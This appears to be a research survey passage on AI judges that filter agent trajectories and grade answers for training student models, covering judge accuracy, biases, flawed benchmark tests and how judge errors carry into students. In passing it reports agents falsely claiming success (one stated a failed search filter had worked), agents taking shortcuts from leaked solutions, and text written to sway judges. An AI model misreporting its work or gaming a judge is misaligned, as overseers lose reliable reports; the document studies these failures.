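Newer models make better judges. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 judge models on 1,019 attempts at web, phone, Ubuntu and Windows tasks. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. It accepted 91.1% of the successful attempts and 11.1% of the failed ones.

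Accuracy fell sharply on 284 hard cases, mostly attempts on which the human annotators had disagreed. Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of these cases. A program that rejected every attempt would have scored about the same, because about 70% of the hard cases are failures. The average judge was right on 52%.

False accepts outnumbered false rejects by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. But judges can also be too strict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reran AgentRewardBench with newer judges, giving them a shortened text version of each page and no screenshots. The judges that write out an answer, including GPT-5.6, had 77–89% precision but 35–65% recall. At a threshold of 0.5, Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability for each yes-or-no question, had lower precision (65.3%) but higher recall (88.0%). Developers who want fewer false accepts can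 raise the threshold.

How a judge gathers evidence can matter as much as which model it runs on. Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which writes its criteria from the task before seeing the attempt. For each criterion, it picks out the most relevant screenshots and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. The researchers compared it with an older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark on 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators. The last column of the table gives φ/ψ, the factor by which a filter multiplies the ratio of good to bad work.

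| Judge | Test set | Good attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted | φ/ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | Rosset and colleagues | 88% | 60% | 1.5 |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | Rosset and colleagues | 82% | 28% | 2.9 |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | Rosset and colleagues | 69% | 8% | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sun and colleagues, all cases | 91% | 11% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sun and colleagues, hard cases | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
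| Qwen3-VL-30B | Sun and colleagues, all cases | 99.8% | 54% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Sun and colleagues, hard cases | 99% | 98.5% | 1.0 |

On the hard cases, filtering with Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model, would leave the proportion of successful attempts unchanged. Acceptance by one of the best judges multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by eight or nine. Even so, more than a third of the attempts that the Universal Verifier accepted were failures, because only about one in six of the 106 attempts had succeeded.

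On another 140 attempts, labelled in-house, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failures. Its developers refined it against those same labels, so 8% is the safer estimate. On the same set, moving the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to the stronger GPT-5.2 cut its false accepts from 45% of failures to 10%, but raised its false rejects from 24% of successes to 44%.

### Errors of rule-based checks

Answer matching can reject a correct answer because of its wording. In one WebArena task, the agent has to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If it replies with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, it fails, because the check accepts only the park's name by itself.

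Software tests can be too strict in a similar way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. A solution passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the original human fix and breaks nothing that worked before. OpenAI audited 138 of these problems in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

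That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and flawed problems are likely to be common among those. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description doesn't mention. One set of tests, for the code checker Pylint, imports a function called `get_annotation`. A programmer could fix the problem without creating a function of that name, but the tests would then crash. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, describes a single bug, but its tests also check the fixes for two others.

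Such tests can favour a model that has memorised the original fix. In one problem from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. A filter that used these tests would keep attempts like this and discard correct solutions by models that had never seen the fix.

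Tests can also accept wrong code, because they cover only part of what the task requires. OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that accept incomplete solutions, while AI agents put the figure at 4.1%. The reviewers looked closely only at the 286 tasks that an automatic screen had flagged, so they could have missed flaws in the other 445.

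When researchers have audited both kinds of error, they have often found more false rejects than false accepts. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the test scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Annotators checked every attempt the scripts had accepted and found no false accepts. Among the rejected attempts, one annotator found 37 false rejects and the other found 35. In one false reject, the agent had added a spreadsheet column in position D, but the script checked only column C. But in AgentRewardBench, about one in six of the attempts that rule-based checks accepted had failed.

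### What misleads a judge

Judges give some wrong verdicts because they lack knowledge or skill, and others because they respond systematically to something irrelevant. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the second kind. They took pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one, and rewrote them so that the worse answer gained an irrelevant feature and the better one lost it. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

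Length and formatting both affected the judges' verdicts. Making the worse answer longer overturned 66% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts, 30.5% of o4-mini's and 11.2% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Formatting it attractively overturned 41.1%, 13.7% and 22.1%, respectively. Some of these changes reflect instability rather than bias. Across the 12 features Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of only 2% of its 4,504 verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is a clear bias.

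Stronger judges may no longer reward length at all. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked judges to score single answers out of ten, and GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 to 8.78 when the answers were padded. But the researchers had picked the original answers because GPT-4o gave them top marks, so padding had little room to raise the scores.

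A confident tone can also sway a judge. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, stating the worse answer with more certainty overturned 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 35.3% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's, and 68.4% of those from Prometheus-7B, an open model fine-tuned for judging. Fine-tuned judges that write out their verdicts were generally easier to sway than general-purpose models.

Many studies report that judges prefer answers from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges favoured their own family most, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points more than GPT-5.5 did, on a seven-point scale. The ranking of the agents didn't change, but a difference of 0.75 points could decide whether a trajectory passes a filter with a fixed threshold.

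Not every judge has this preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in Gemma judges marking answers to health questions but not in Llama judges. It also found less bias on criteria that are easier to verify. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

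Some of the apparent self-preference has another cause. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it may vote for its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, one Llama model gave its own wrong answers 33.5% of its vote on average, and gave other models' wrong answers even more. Only about half of the earlier findings that the researchers rechecked remained statistically significant.

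A judge can also lack the evidence it needs to check a claim. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer support desk, took correct runs and inserted one fault into each. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. That looks like partial success, but the judge had received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the clean one. It flagged clean runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. Mohammadi therefore proposes a different measure:

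paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The result was zero for these four faults. When the same model was told to check each step, it flagged every fault and none of 100 clean runs. The simulated desk is much simpler than most real work, but the measure would work for any judge.

Accepting an unfinished task as complete accounted for about two-thirds of all wrong verdicts in Sun and colleagues' test and was every judge's most common error. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to buy a box of cereal. It put the box in the cart, stopped, and reported having found the product, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another case, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

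Sun and colleagues traced this error to the judges' reliance on the agent's own text. Varying which screenshots a judge saw changed 5–7% of its verdicts, about as many as rerunning the judge did. Removing the agent's written reasoning and actions changed 22.7%, but it also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so it isn't a remedy.

People make this mistake too. When Rosset and colleagues showed their outside annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably missed real failures, though some may have deferred to a persuasive explanation.

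Judges may also give high scores to text that does not attempt the task or was written to influence the judge. Benchmarks of ordinary attempts contain few such inputs, so a good benchmark result is little evidence that a judge scores them correctly.

### Why a judge ages

An unchanged judge can become less accurate because the models it evaluates keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with difficult mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted nine models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of the problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42–50%. From each group's answers, they built pairs containing one right and one wrong answer by the same model.

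Nine judges were trained on the weaker group's answers, using three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers did better on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

A judge evidently learns something specific to the answers it trained on. Of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers, eight did worse on the weaker models' answers, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. If the only difference were that stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot, these judges should have found the weaker models' answers easier.

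In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, by up to 10.2 points. The study covers only judges fine-tuned for the job, with at most 24 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how quickly a large general-purpose model would lose accuracy. Even so, a developer who changes the teacher or the tasks without measuring the judge again is relying on an old measurement.

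### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Human labels take a lot of time to produce (those for OSReward took about 800 hours), so some developers check a judge against another judge. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a training set for agents that delegate work to other agents and decide which files and tools each may use. GLM-5.2 produced 4,413 trajectories, and a GLM-5.2 judge kept 2,871 of them. To validate the judge without human labels, the researchers drew 100 trajectories at random from the unfiltered set and gave them to GPT-6 Sol with the same inputs and criteria. The two judges agreed on 91.

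One judge must have been wrong on each of the nine disputed trajectories, so together they made at least nine mistakes and their average accuracy is at most 95.5%. It could be much lower, because both judges may have been wrong on some of the 91 trajectories where they agreed. If they erred independently and equally often, 91% agreement would mean that each was right about 95% of the time. But if a convincing final message had led both to accept the same 15 failed attempts, they could still agree on 91% while each was right only about 80% of the time.

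Judges tend to share mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 90% of the time would reach about 97% by majority vote. When Sun and colleagues combined their three best judges this way, accuracy was only about one point higher than the best judge's alone. Judges that read the same record under the same instructions also lack the same evidence. In Mohammadi's support desk, any number of judges could have approved a run whose fault never appeared in the reply.

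The 91% does support the narrower conclusion in *From Procedures to Permissions* that the choice between these two models makes little difference to what the filter keeps. It is also some evidence that GLM-5.2 doesn't strongly prefer its own work, since GPT-6 Sol comes from a different family. Students trained on the judge's selection did better than students trained on a random one, so the verdicts carry some information about quality. But none of this shows how many of the 2,871 trajectories failed.

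Estimating that number requires human labels, though not necessarily many. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, also used a sample of 100 trajectories, but had two people label 50 each. The judge agreed with them on 97% of its verdicts about task success, close to its 96.4% agreement with a second judge. With three mismatches in 100, the judge's true rate of disagreement with human annotators could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

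## When an imperfect filter still produces a better student

A judge that wrongly accepts several failed trajectories in every hundred can still improve a student, and under some conditions a much worse judge can too. How many mistakes a filter can make and still help the student depends on how much of the pool is wrong before filtering.

### The breakdown point

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about when an imperfect filter still produces a better student, for a student far simpler than a language model. The student is a linear classifier, which gives each input one of two labels depending on which side of a flat boundary it lies. The inputs form two overlapping clouds, one for each label. A generator acts as the teacher, labelling the training inputs and getting a share p of them wrong. A filter then keeps each correctly labelled example with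 probability φ and each wrongly labelled one with probability ψ.

With unlimited training data, the result depends only on whether p lies below or above the breakdown point:

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Below this threshold, the student agrees with the best possible classifier on every input, but above it the student learns the two labels in reverse and so disagrees on every input.

The breakdown point p* is the error rate in the pool at which half of the kept examples are wrong. The filter keeps right and wrong fractions of (1 − p)φ and pψ, which are equal when p = φ/(φ + ψ), another way of writing p*. Each wrong label pulls the boundary in the opposite direction from a right one. With unlimited data, chance variation averages out, so the larger group determines the boundary's direction.

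Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right examples and 30% of wrong ones. Then p* is 0.75, compared with 0.5 without a filter. From a pool of 1,000 examples, 700 of them wrong, this judge keeps 270 right examples and 210 wrong ones, so 44% of the filtered data is wrong. With unlimited data in these proportions, a student trained on the filtered data would still learn the labels perfectly, while one trained on the unfiltered data would learn them backwards.

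Applied to some of the judges of computer tasks described earlier, the formula gives these values:

| Filter | φ/ψ | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, hard cases | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all cases | 8.2 | 0.89 |

These numbers are not safety limits for a language model. A classifier choosing between two labels returns only the more likely one, so it can be as accurate when 56% of its training labels are correct as when all of them are. A language model tends to reproduce the frequencies in its data, so one that picks its tokens partly at random could still give the wrong answer 44% of the time. However, most questions have more than two possible answers. If the wrong answers are spread over many values, the right one can be the most common even when it makes up less than half of the data.

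The theorem also doesn't account for how many examples the filter keeps, which matters when data is limited. Feng and colleagues simulated finite training sets and found that with a weak filter, the student did best at around 10,000 examples and got worse with more. A plausible reason is that a larger set lets the student learn the filter's systematic errors.

### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues then trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices, five numbers that characterise each matrix. They counted an answer as right if its total error was below 1%. After training on 200,000 correct examples, this generator got 20.2% of new matrices right.

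For 60.4% of matrices, at least one of the 50 candidates from a wider search was right, but the candidate to which the generator gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time. The basic argument for filtering is that an outside check can find good answers in a model's output that the model itself cannot identify.

The researchers trained transformers from scratch on up to 10 million of the generator's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million examples produced a student worse than the generator, a decline known as model collapse. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. Other filters kept every correct answer and a fixed share of the incorrect ones, and the students improved steadily as p* rose.

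At the largest data size, the student overtook its generator when p* reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem predicts, but the error rate in their accuracy table is about 0.80. The filtering formula implies that roughly two-thirds of the student's data at that point missed the 1% tolerance. The student therefore did better than the theorem suggests, perhaps because many of the wrong answers were near misses.

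Their other experiment used news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of human-written summaries and had it summarise every article in the set. Then they compared four ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on:

- **Perfect information** keeps the summaries that share the most words with the human-written ones.
- **Llama-3** keeps those with the lowest perplexity, meaning the ones that Llama-3 finds least surprising. This model had trained on the full set and wrote better summaries than the generator.
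- **Llama-2** does the same with the generator's own perplexity.
- **Random choice** ignores quality.

Students trained on the summaries Llama-2 selected did better than the generator, while Llama-3's selections were about as useful as random ones. The researchers' estimate of p*, made before training, was also higher for Llama-2. They suggest that Llama-2 tends to select summaries that are easy to learn from, and that Llama-3's preferences are less closely related to Llama-2's output.

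The experiment shows that φ and ψ describe a judge paired with a particular teacher, so a model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at filtering them. It doesn't show that strong models make poor judges, because Llama-3 was used to compute perplexity, not to evaluate the summaries directly. Perplexity mostly measures how closely a text resembles what the model would write itself. A judge with written instructions might have chosen much better.

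Selection with perfect information worked best. Training on an eighth of the summaries, chosen this way, produced a better student than training on the full set of human-written summaries. Part of that advantage may come from using word overlap both to select the summaries and to grade the students.

### When the average looks safe

The theorem assumes that examples are selected independently, so keeping one doesn't change another's chance of being kept. Best-of-n and per-task quotas break this assumption. So does keeping the top eighth of a ranked list, as in the news experiment, though this probably matters little in a large pool.

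Assuming that the same φ and ψ apply throughout the pool is more dangerous. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts at fixing bugs in a calendar library, and 100 of them involve time zones. On the other 900, the judge accepts 90% of sound repairs and 10% of failed ones, but it can't distinguish sound from failed time-zone repairs and accepts 90% of both.

| Tasks | Good in pool | Bad in pool | Good kept | Bad kept | p | p* |
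|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 630 | 270 | 567 | 27 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Time zones | 30 | 70 | 27 | 63 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| All | 660 | 340 | 594 | 90 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

Overall, the error rate is less than half of the breakdown point, and 87% of the kept repairs are good. On time zones, the judge might as well not be there, and 70% of the kept repairs are bad. A student flexible enough to treat time zones as a separate kind of problem, as any large language model is, will learn mostly bad habits for them. The average gives no warning because time zones supply only a tenth of the attempts. (The next section covers experiments with clustered errors of this sort.)

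### Filtered and unfiltered students

The most direct way to test a filter on language models is to train one student on all the data and another on only what the filter keeps. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Terminal-Universe*, using tasks they built by reconstructing the files and software around old agent trajectories. An agent wrote tests for each new task, the teacher attempted the task, and the filter kept the trajectories that passed every test. The student was Qwen3.5-27B. The scores are averages over six runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the spread between runs in brackets.

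| Training tasks | All trajectories | Passing trajectories only |
|---|---|---|
| Within one codebase | 56.0 (3.3), from 35,100 | 56.4 (2.6), from 25,400 |
| Across two codebases | 53.2 (2.1), from 7,100 | 55.4 (2.7), from 3,500 |

The 0.4-point gap on the easier tasks is far smaller than the spread. The 2.2-point gap on the harder tasks is also within the spread of the filtered score. If the spreads are standard deviations, a 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 5 points, so the paper's conclusion that filtering matters more on harder tasks is plausible but unproven. The practical benefit is firmer, because the filtered students cost less to train and did at least as well on average with 28% and 51% less data.

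The direction of the result fits the theorem. The teacher passed 72.3% of the easier tasks, so the unfiltered data for those was mostly correct. It passed only 49.2% of the harder tasks, so the unfiltered data there was almost exactly at the breakdown point for training without a filter.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Its method trains a model to write solutions that differ from its earlier ones, and one experiment removed incorrect solutions before the last stage of training. The share of problems solved on a single attempt rose on all three programming benchmarks. Coverage, the share solved at least once in several attempts, clearly rose only on DS-1000. DS-1000 also had the lowest share of passing solutions before filtering, at 28%, compared with 67% and 62% on the other two.

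### When filtering for correctness doesn't help

In several experiments with difficult mathematics and programming problems, filtering did not produce a better student. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out how best to build a training set for reasoning. To test filters, they generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied each filter, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the remaining answers. No filter clearly beat training on all the answers in mathematics, code or science, so they did not filter answers for their final set of 1.2 million examples. The student trained on that set was the best model of its size built on public data at the time.

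*OpenCodeReasoning* (Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2025) compared training on programming solutions that passed their tests with training on the full set, about two-thirds of which had failed at least one test. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison with one DeepSeek-R1 solution per problem. *Hint Tuning* (2026), a method for training reasoning models on small sets, compared training on all 1,000 of its reasoning traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers.

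| Study | Benchmark | All answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Mathematics average | 65.6% (63,200) | 61.4% (31,600) |
| Ahmad and colleagues | LiveCodeBench | 54.1% (445,618) | 47.0% (151,251) |
| He and colleagues | 105 LiveCodeBench problems | 32.9% (46,600) | 25.2% (13,000) |
| *Hint Tuning* | AIME 2025 | 50.0% (1,000) | 43.3% (421) |
| *Hint Tuning* | HMMT 2025 | 53.3% (1,000) | 33.3% (421) |

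The numbers in brackets are the numbers of training examples. In the first row, a GPT model decided which answers were correct. The last two rows rest on little evidence, because each contest has only 30 problems and the differences are two and six problems.

The unfiltered student also had more data in every row, but that doesn't fully explain the results. Guha and colleagues trained another student on 31,600 randomly chosen answers, and it also scored higher, at 64.8%, than the student trained on the GPT model's selection. Ahmad and colleagues trained a student on 151,251 solutions that had all failed, and it scored 52.3%, more than five points above the student trained only on correct ones.

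Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, so their filter raised the share of correct solutions but also tilted the training set towards easy tasks. That tilt hurt the student more than the errors did. The traces in *Hint Tuning* suggest the same cause, since the correctness filter removed mostly long explorations of difficult problems. When each problem has only one solution, as in He and colleagues' comparison, rejecting a solution also removes its problem from the training set. Their filter cut the number of problems by 72%.

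These results also show where the theorem stops applying. By its standard, the full set in *OpenCodeReasoning* was well past the breakdown point for unfiltered data, yet it produced the best student of the three. In the theorem, a wrong example is just one wrong label. But a student imitates the whole of a failed attempt at a hard programming problem, which may contain thousands of tokens of sensible analysis and a single slip at the end.

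### Right and wrong answers to the same questions

An experiment has to keep the questions fixed to separate correctness from difficulty. He and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B as its own teacher. They took 4,989 problems for which the model had written at least one solution that passed their tests and at least one that failed, and built three training sets, each with one solution per problem. Pass@1 is the share of test problems solved in one attempt, and pass@10 is the share solved at least once in ten attempts.

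| Training set | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Solutions that passed | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Solutions that failed | 34.0% | 54.9% |

With the questions held fixed, correct solutions were the best training data on both measures. But all three students had a lower pass@1 than the original model, so filtering only reduced the harm on that measure. The benchmark has only 105 problems, and the improvement in pass@10 over the original model is about four problems. Random solutions also gave a lower pass@1 than failed ones, although a mix of correct and failed solutions should score between the two, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

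The tests in this experiment came from HardTestGen, a method by He et al. in which a language model writes programs that generate test inputs. Some inputs are meant to catch solutions that look right but are too slow or miss a special case. The expected outputs come from running correct human-written solutions on those inputs. When used to judge programs written by language models, the tests averaged 11.3 points higher in precision and 17.5 points higher in recall than existing tests.

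The difference was largest on hard problems. On the hardest group from one contest site, only 21.7% of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed the tests in TACO, an older collection, were correct. Of those that passed the new tests, 60.0% were correct. Both sets of tests judged the same programs, so the new tests have a φ/ψ about 5.4 times as high. This estimate is rough, because the percentages would fit a sample with only 19 correct programs. For programs by GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes, average precision on that site's problems rose only from 88.6% to 94.9%.

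He and colleagues didn't train a student on solutions selected with the TACO tests, so they have no direct measure of what better tests add to a filter. They did compare the TACO tests with the new tests as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training with the TACO tests lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@1 from 38.5% to 37.0%, while training with the new tests raised it to 39.4%. Pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with the TACO tests and to 64.8% with the new tests.

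### Choosing among successes

A judge may be most useful for filtering trajectories that have already passed their tests, if a correct result is only part of what makes a trajectory worth imitating. *Meta-Task* (2026), a method for generating terminal tasks, started with 5,004 such trajectories and used a judge to remove more than a third of them. Some of the removed trajectories came from tasks whose code comments or example files gave away too much of the solution, which led the agent to take shortcuts. Others were too short to teach much. The student trained on the remaining 3,221 had a single-attempt success rate 3.3 points higher than the student trained on all 5,004.

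Wu and colleagues' comparison in *ClawTrack* supports this more strongly, because both training sets had 5,000 trajectories. The random set contained only successful runs, so the other set's advantage of 10 to 19 points came from grading the process rather than from checking the outcome. The advantage grew as the student's size increased from 14 to 30 to 80 billion parameters.

A judge of behaviour may also protect against a different kind of failure than an outcome check does. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with agents that train other models, the student whose training data was selected by outcome alone improved the model in eight of twelve settings but completed a training run in only ten. The student whose data was selected by behaviour alone improved the model in seven settings and completed a run in all twelve. The sample is small, but it suggests that filtering out bad habits made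 the student more dependable.

### Keeping a failed run without its mistakes

Discarding every failed trajectory has a drawback that may not show up in a final score. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, notes that agents have to diagnose problems and recover from them during failed installations, version conflicts and abandoned repairs. A filter that keeps only successful runs can remove much of this material. *Terminal-Universe* addresses this by keeping failures that the agent goes on to fix. In its longer sessions, where a simulated user makes several successive requests, 69.6% of the kept records contain a failed round that the agent later repaired.

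Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, keep failed runs but stop the student from imitating their mistakes. They give each step a weight w, which changes the training loss to

loss(θ) = − average over trajectories of Σₜ wₜ log p(zₜ | q, hₜ; θ)

A judge reads each failed run and marks its harmful steps, such as an edit that introduces a bug. Tokens in those steps get a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. The harmful steps remain in the context, so the student learns how the teacher responds to the mistakes without learning to make them.

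The researchers tested this on SWE-bench Verified, with 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts at fixing software bugs. The student had 32 billion parameters.

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Successful runs | 30.9% |
| Successful runs, plus failed runs with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
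| Successful and failed runs, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone produced about 90% of the improvement that training on successful runs did. When the researchers reviewed 20 trajectories by hand, they classed at most 24% of the steps in failed runs as mistakes, which helps explain this result. Ordinary filtering was still worthwhile because adding the failed runs unmasked lowered the score by 2.4 points, even though it doubled the data.

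Masking added 1.3 points to ordinary filtering, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.3. That gain is only slightly larger than the average difference of 1.1 points between two students trained on the same data from different random starting points. On failed runs alone, masking added 1.1 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.8. This second comparison is more reliable because it combines five training runs.

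The judge that produced these gains was poor. On 444 hand-labelled steps, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it flagged weren't harmful. Slinko and colleagues conclude that even imperfect filtering is better than keeping everything or discarding every failure. But when the same judge also masked steps in successful runs, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. The judge was instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path it could come up with, so in successful runs it may often have flagged detours that turned out to be useful. And because it missed most of the harmful steps in that sample, even the best student probably trained on most of the teacher's mistakes.

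## How a judge's mistakes become the student's habits

A student trained on a judge's mistakes may repeat them only on the inputs where it saw them, which does little harm, or it may form a habit and apply it to inputs that no judge has seen. The outcome depends mostly on whether the mistakes share a pattern the student can recognise. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts fifty calendar repairs. If all of them suppress the error message, the student can learn to suppress error messages, but if they fail in fifty different ways, it can do little more than memorise them.

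### Twelve answers about former states

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs. All the runs used reinforcement learning, with the judge's verdicts serving as rewards rather than as a filter on training data. The students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

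An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" half a point. The student wrote eight replies to each question, and training made a reply more likely if it earned more than the average of the eight. Suppose seven replies name Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire and one says "I don't know". If the judge rejects Rome, the average reward is 0.06 and only "I don't know" earns more, so training makes that reply more likely.

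The judges gave each answer a probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.5, one judge (Qwen3.5-9B) accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and its students learned to answer everything. To make students more cautious, the researchers raised the threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of answers, which for Llama's answers meant a threshold of 0.98. At that threshold, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, a correct answer, because it gave it only a 96% chance of being right.

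Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. The researchers then asked about 270 other former states. Before training, Llama could name 187 of these capitals. After training, it refused to give 98% of those 187, but only 1% of the present-day capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the former-state capitals it had refused, so training had not erased most of these answers.

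To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied the judge's rejections at a more lenient threshold, where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve known capitals. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals in the test when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all. Each figure is an average of three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% and from 79% to 100%, respectively.

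A stricter grader, copied from another judge, caused losses with fewer rejections. Llama refused 31% of the questions about capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. Qwen refused 15%, 41%, and 76% in the same three cases.

The students also exaggerated their judges' uneven treatment of topics. One strict judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The student it trained refused to answer 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day states.

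### What spreads and what stays

Yue and Vance compared many kinds of error by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions. A result of 100% would mean that the error carried over in full.

| Error in the grader | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen at random | 1% |
| Rejects correct answers to a random half of the questions of every kind | 4% |
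| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rejects the correct answers that a strict judge doubts | 17–27% |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 26% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejects correct answers mainly on certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

For the first row, the grader always accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers, picked by a formula with no recognisable pattern. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the student's wrong answers to the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, which is what chance would give. The student had memorised individual wrong answers and learned nothing that carried over to new questions.

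A student can apply a preference for long answers to any question, because length doesn't depend on what is asked. In all eight runs with graders that rewarded long answers, the students gave longer answers to new questions. Students can also easily recognise a kind of question, which explains the last row. Whether an error is a false reject or a false accept seems to matter less. In a direct test, false rejects did not carry over significantly more.

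Students also learned little of what the judge knew. Those trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained student was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed most. Graders that knew the answers added about one corrected answer per hundred questions. On a new question, the student can't consult the grader, so it has only its own confidence and whatever it has learned about kinds of question and forms of answer.

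This suggests a remedy for teaching a student when to abstain. Without using any judge, the researchers rewarded a student for giving the answer that at least 20 of 32 samples, drawn from it before training, agreed on. On average, it scored within 0.2 points (out of 100) of students trained with the answer key, and it refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The remedy failed for one of six combinations of student and question set, where the student was overconfident and needed a stricter cut-off.

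### A loss that averages hide

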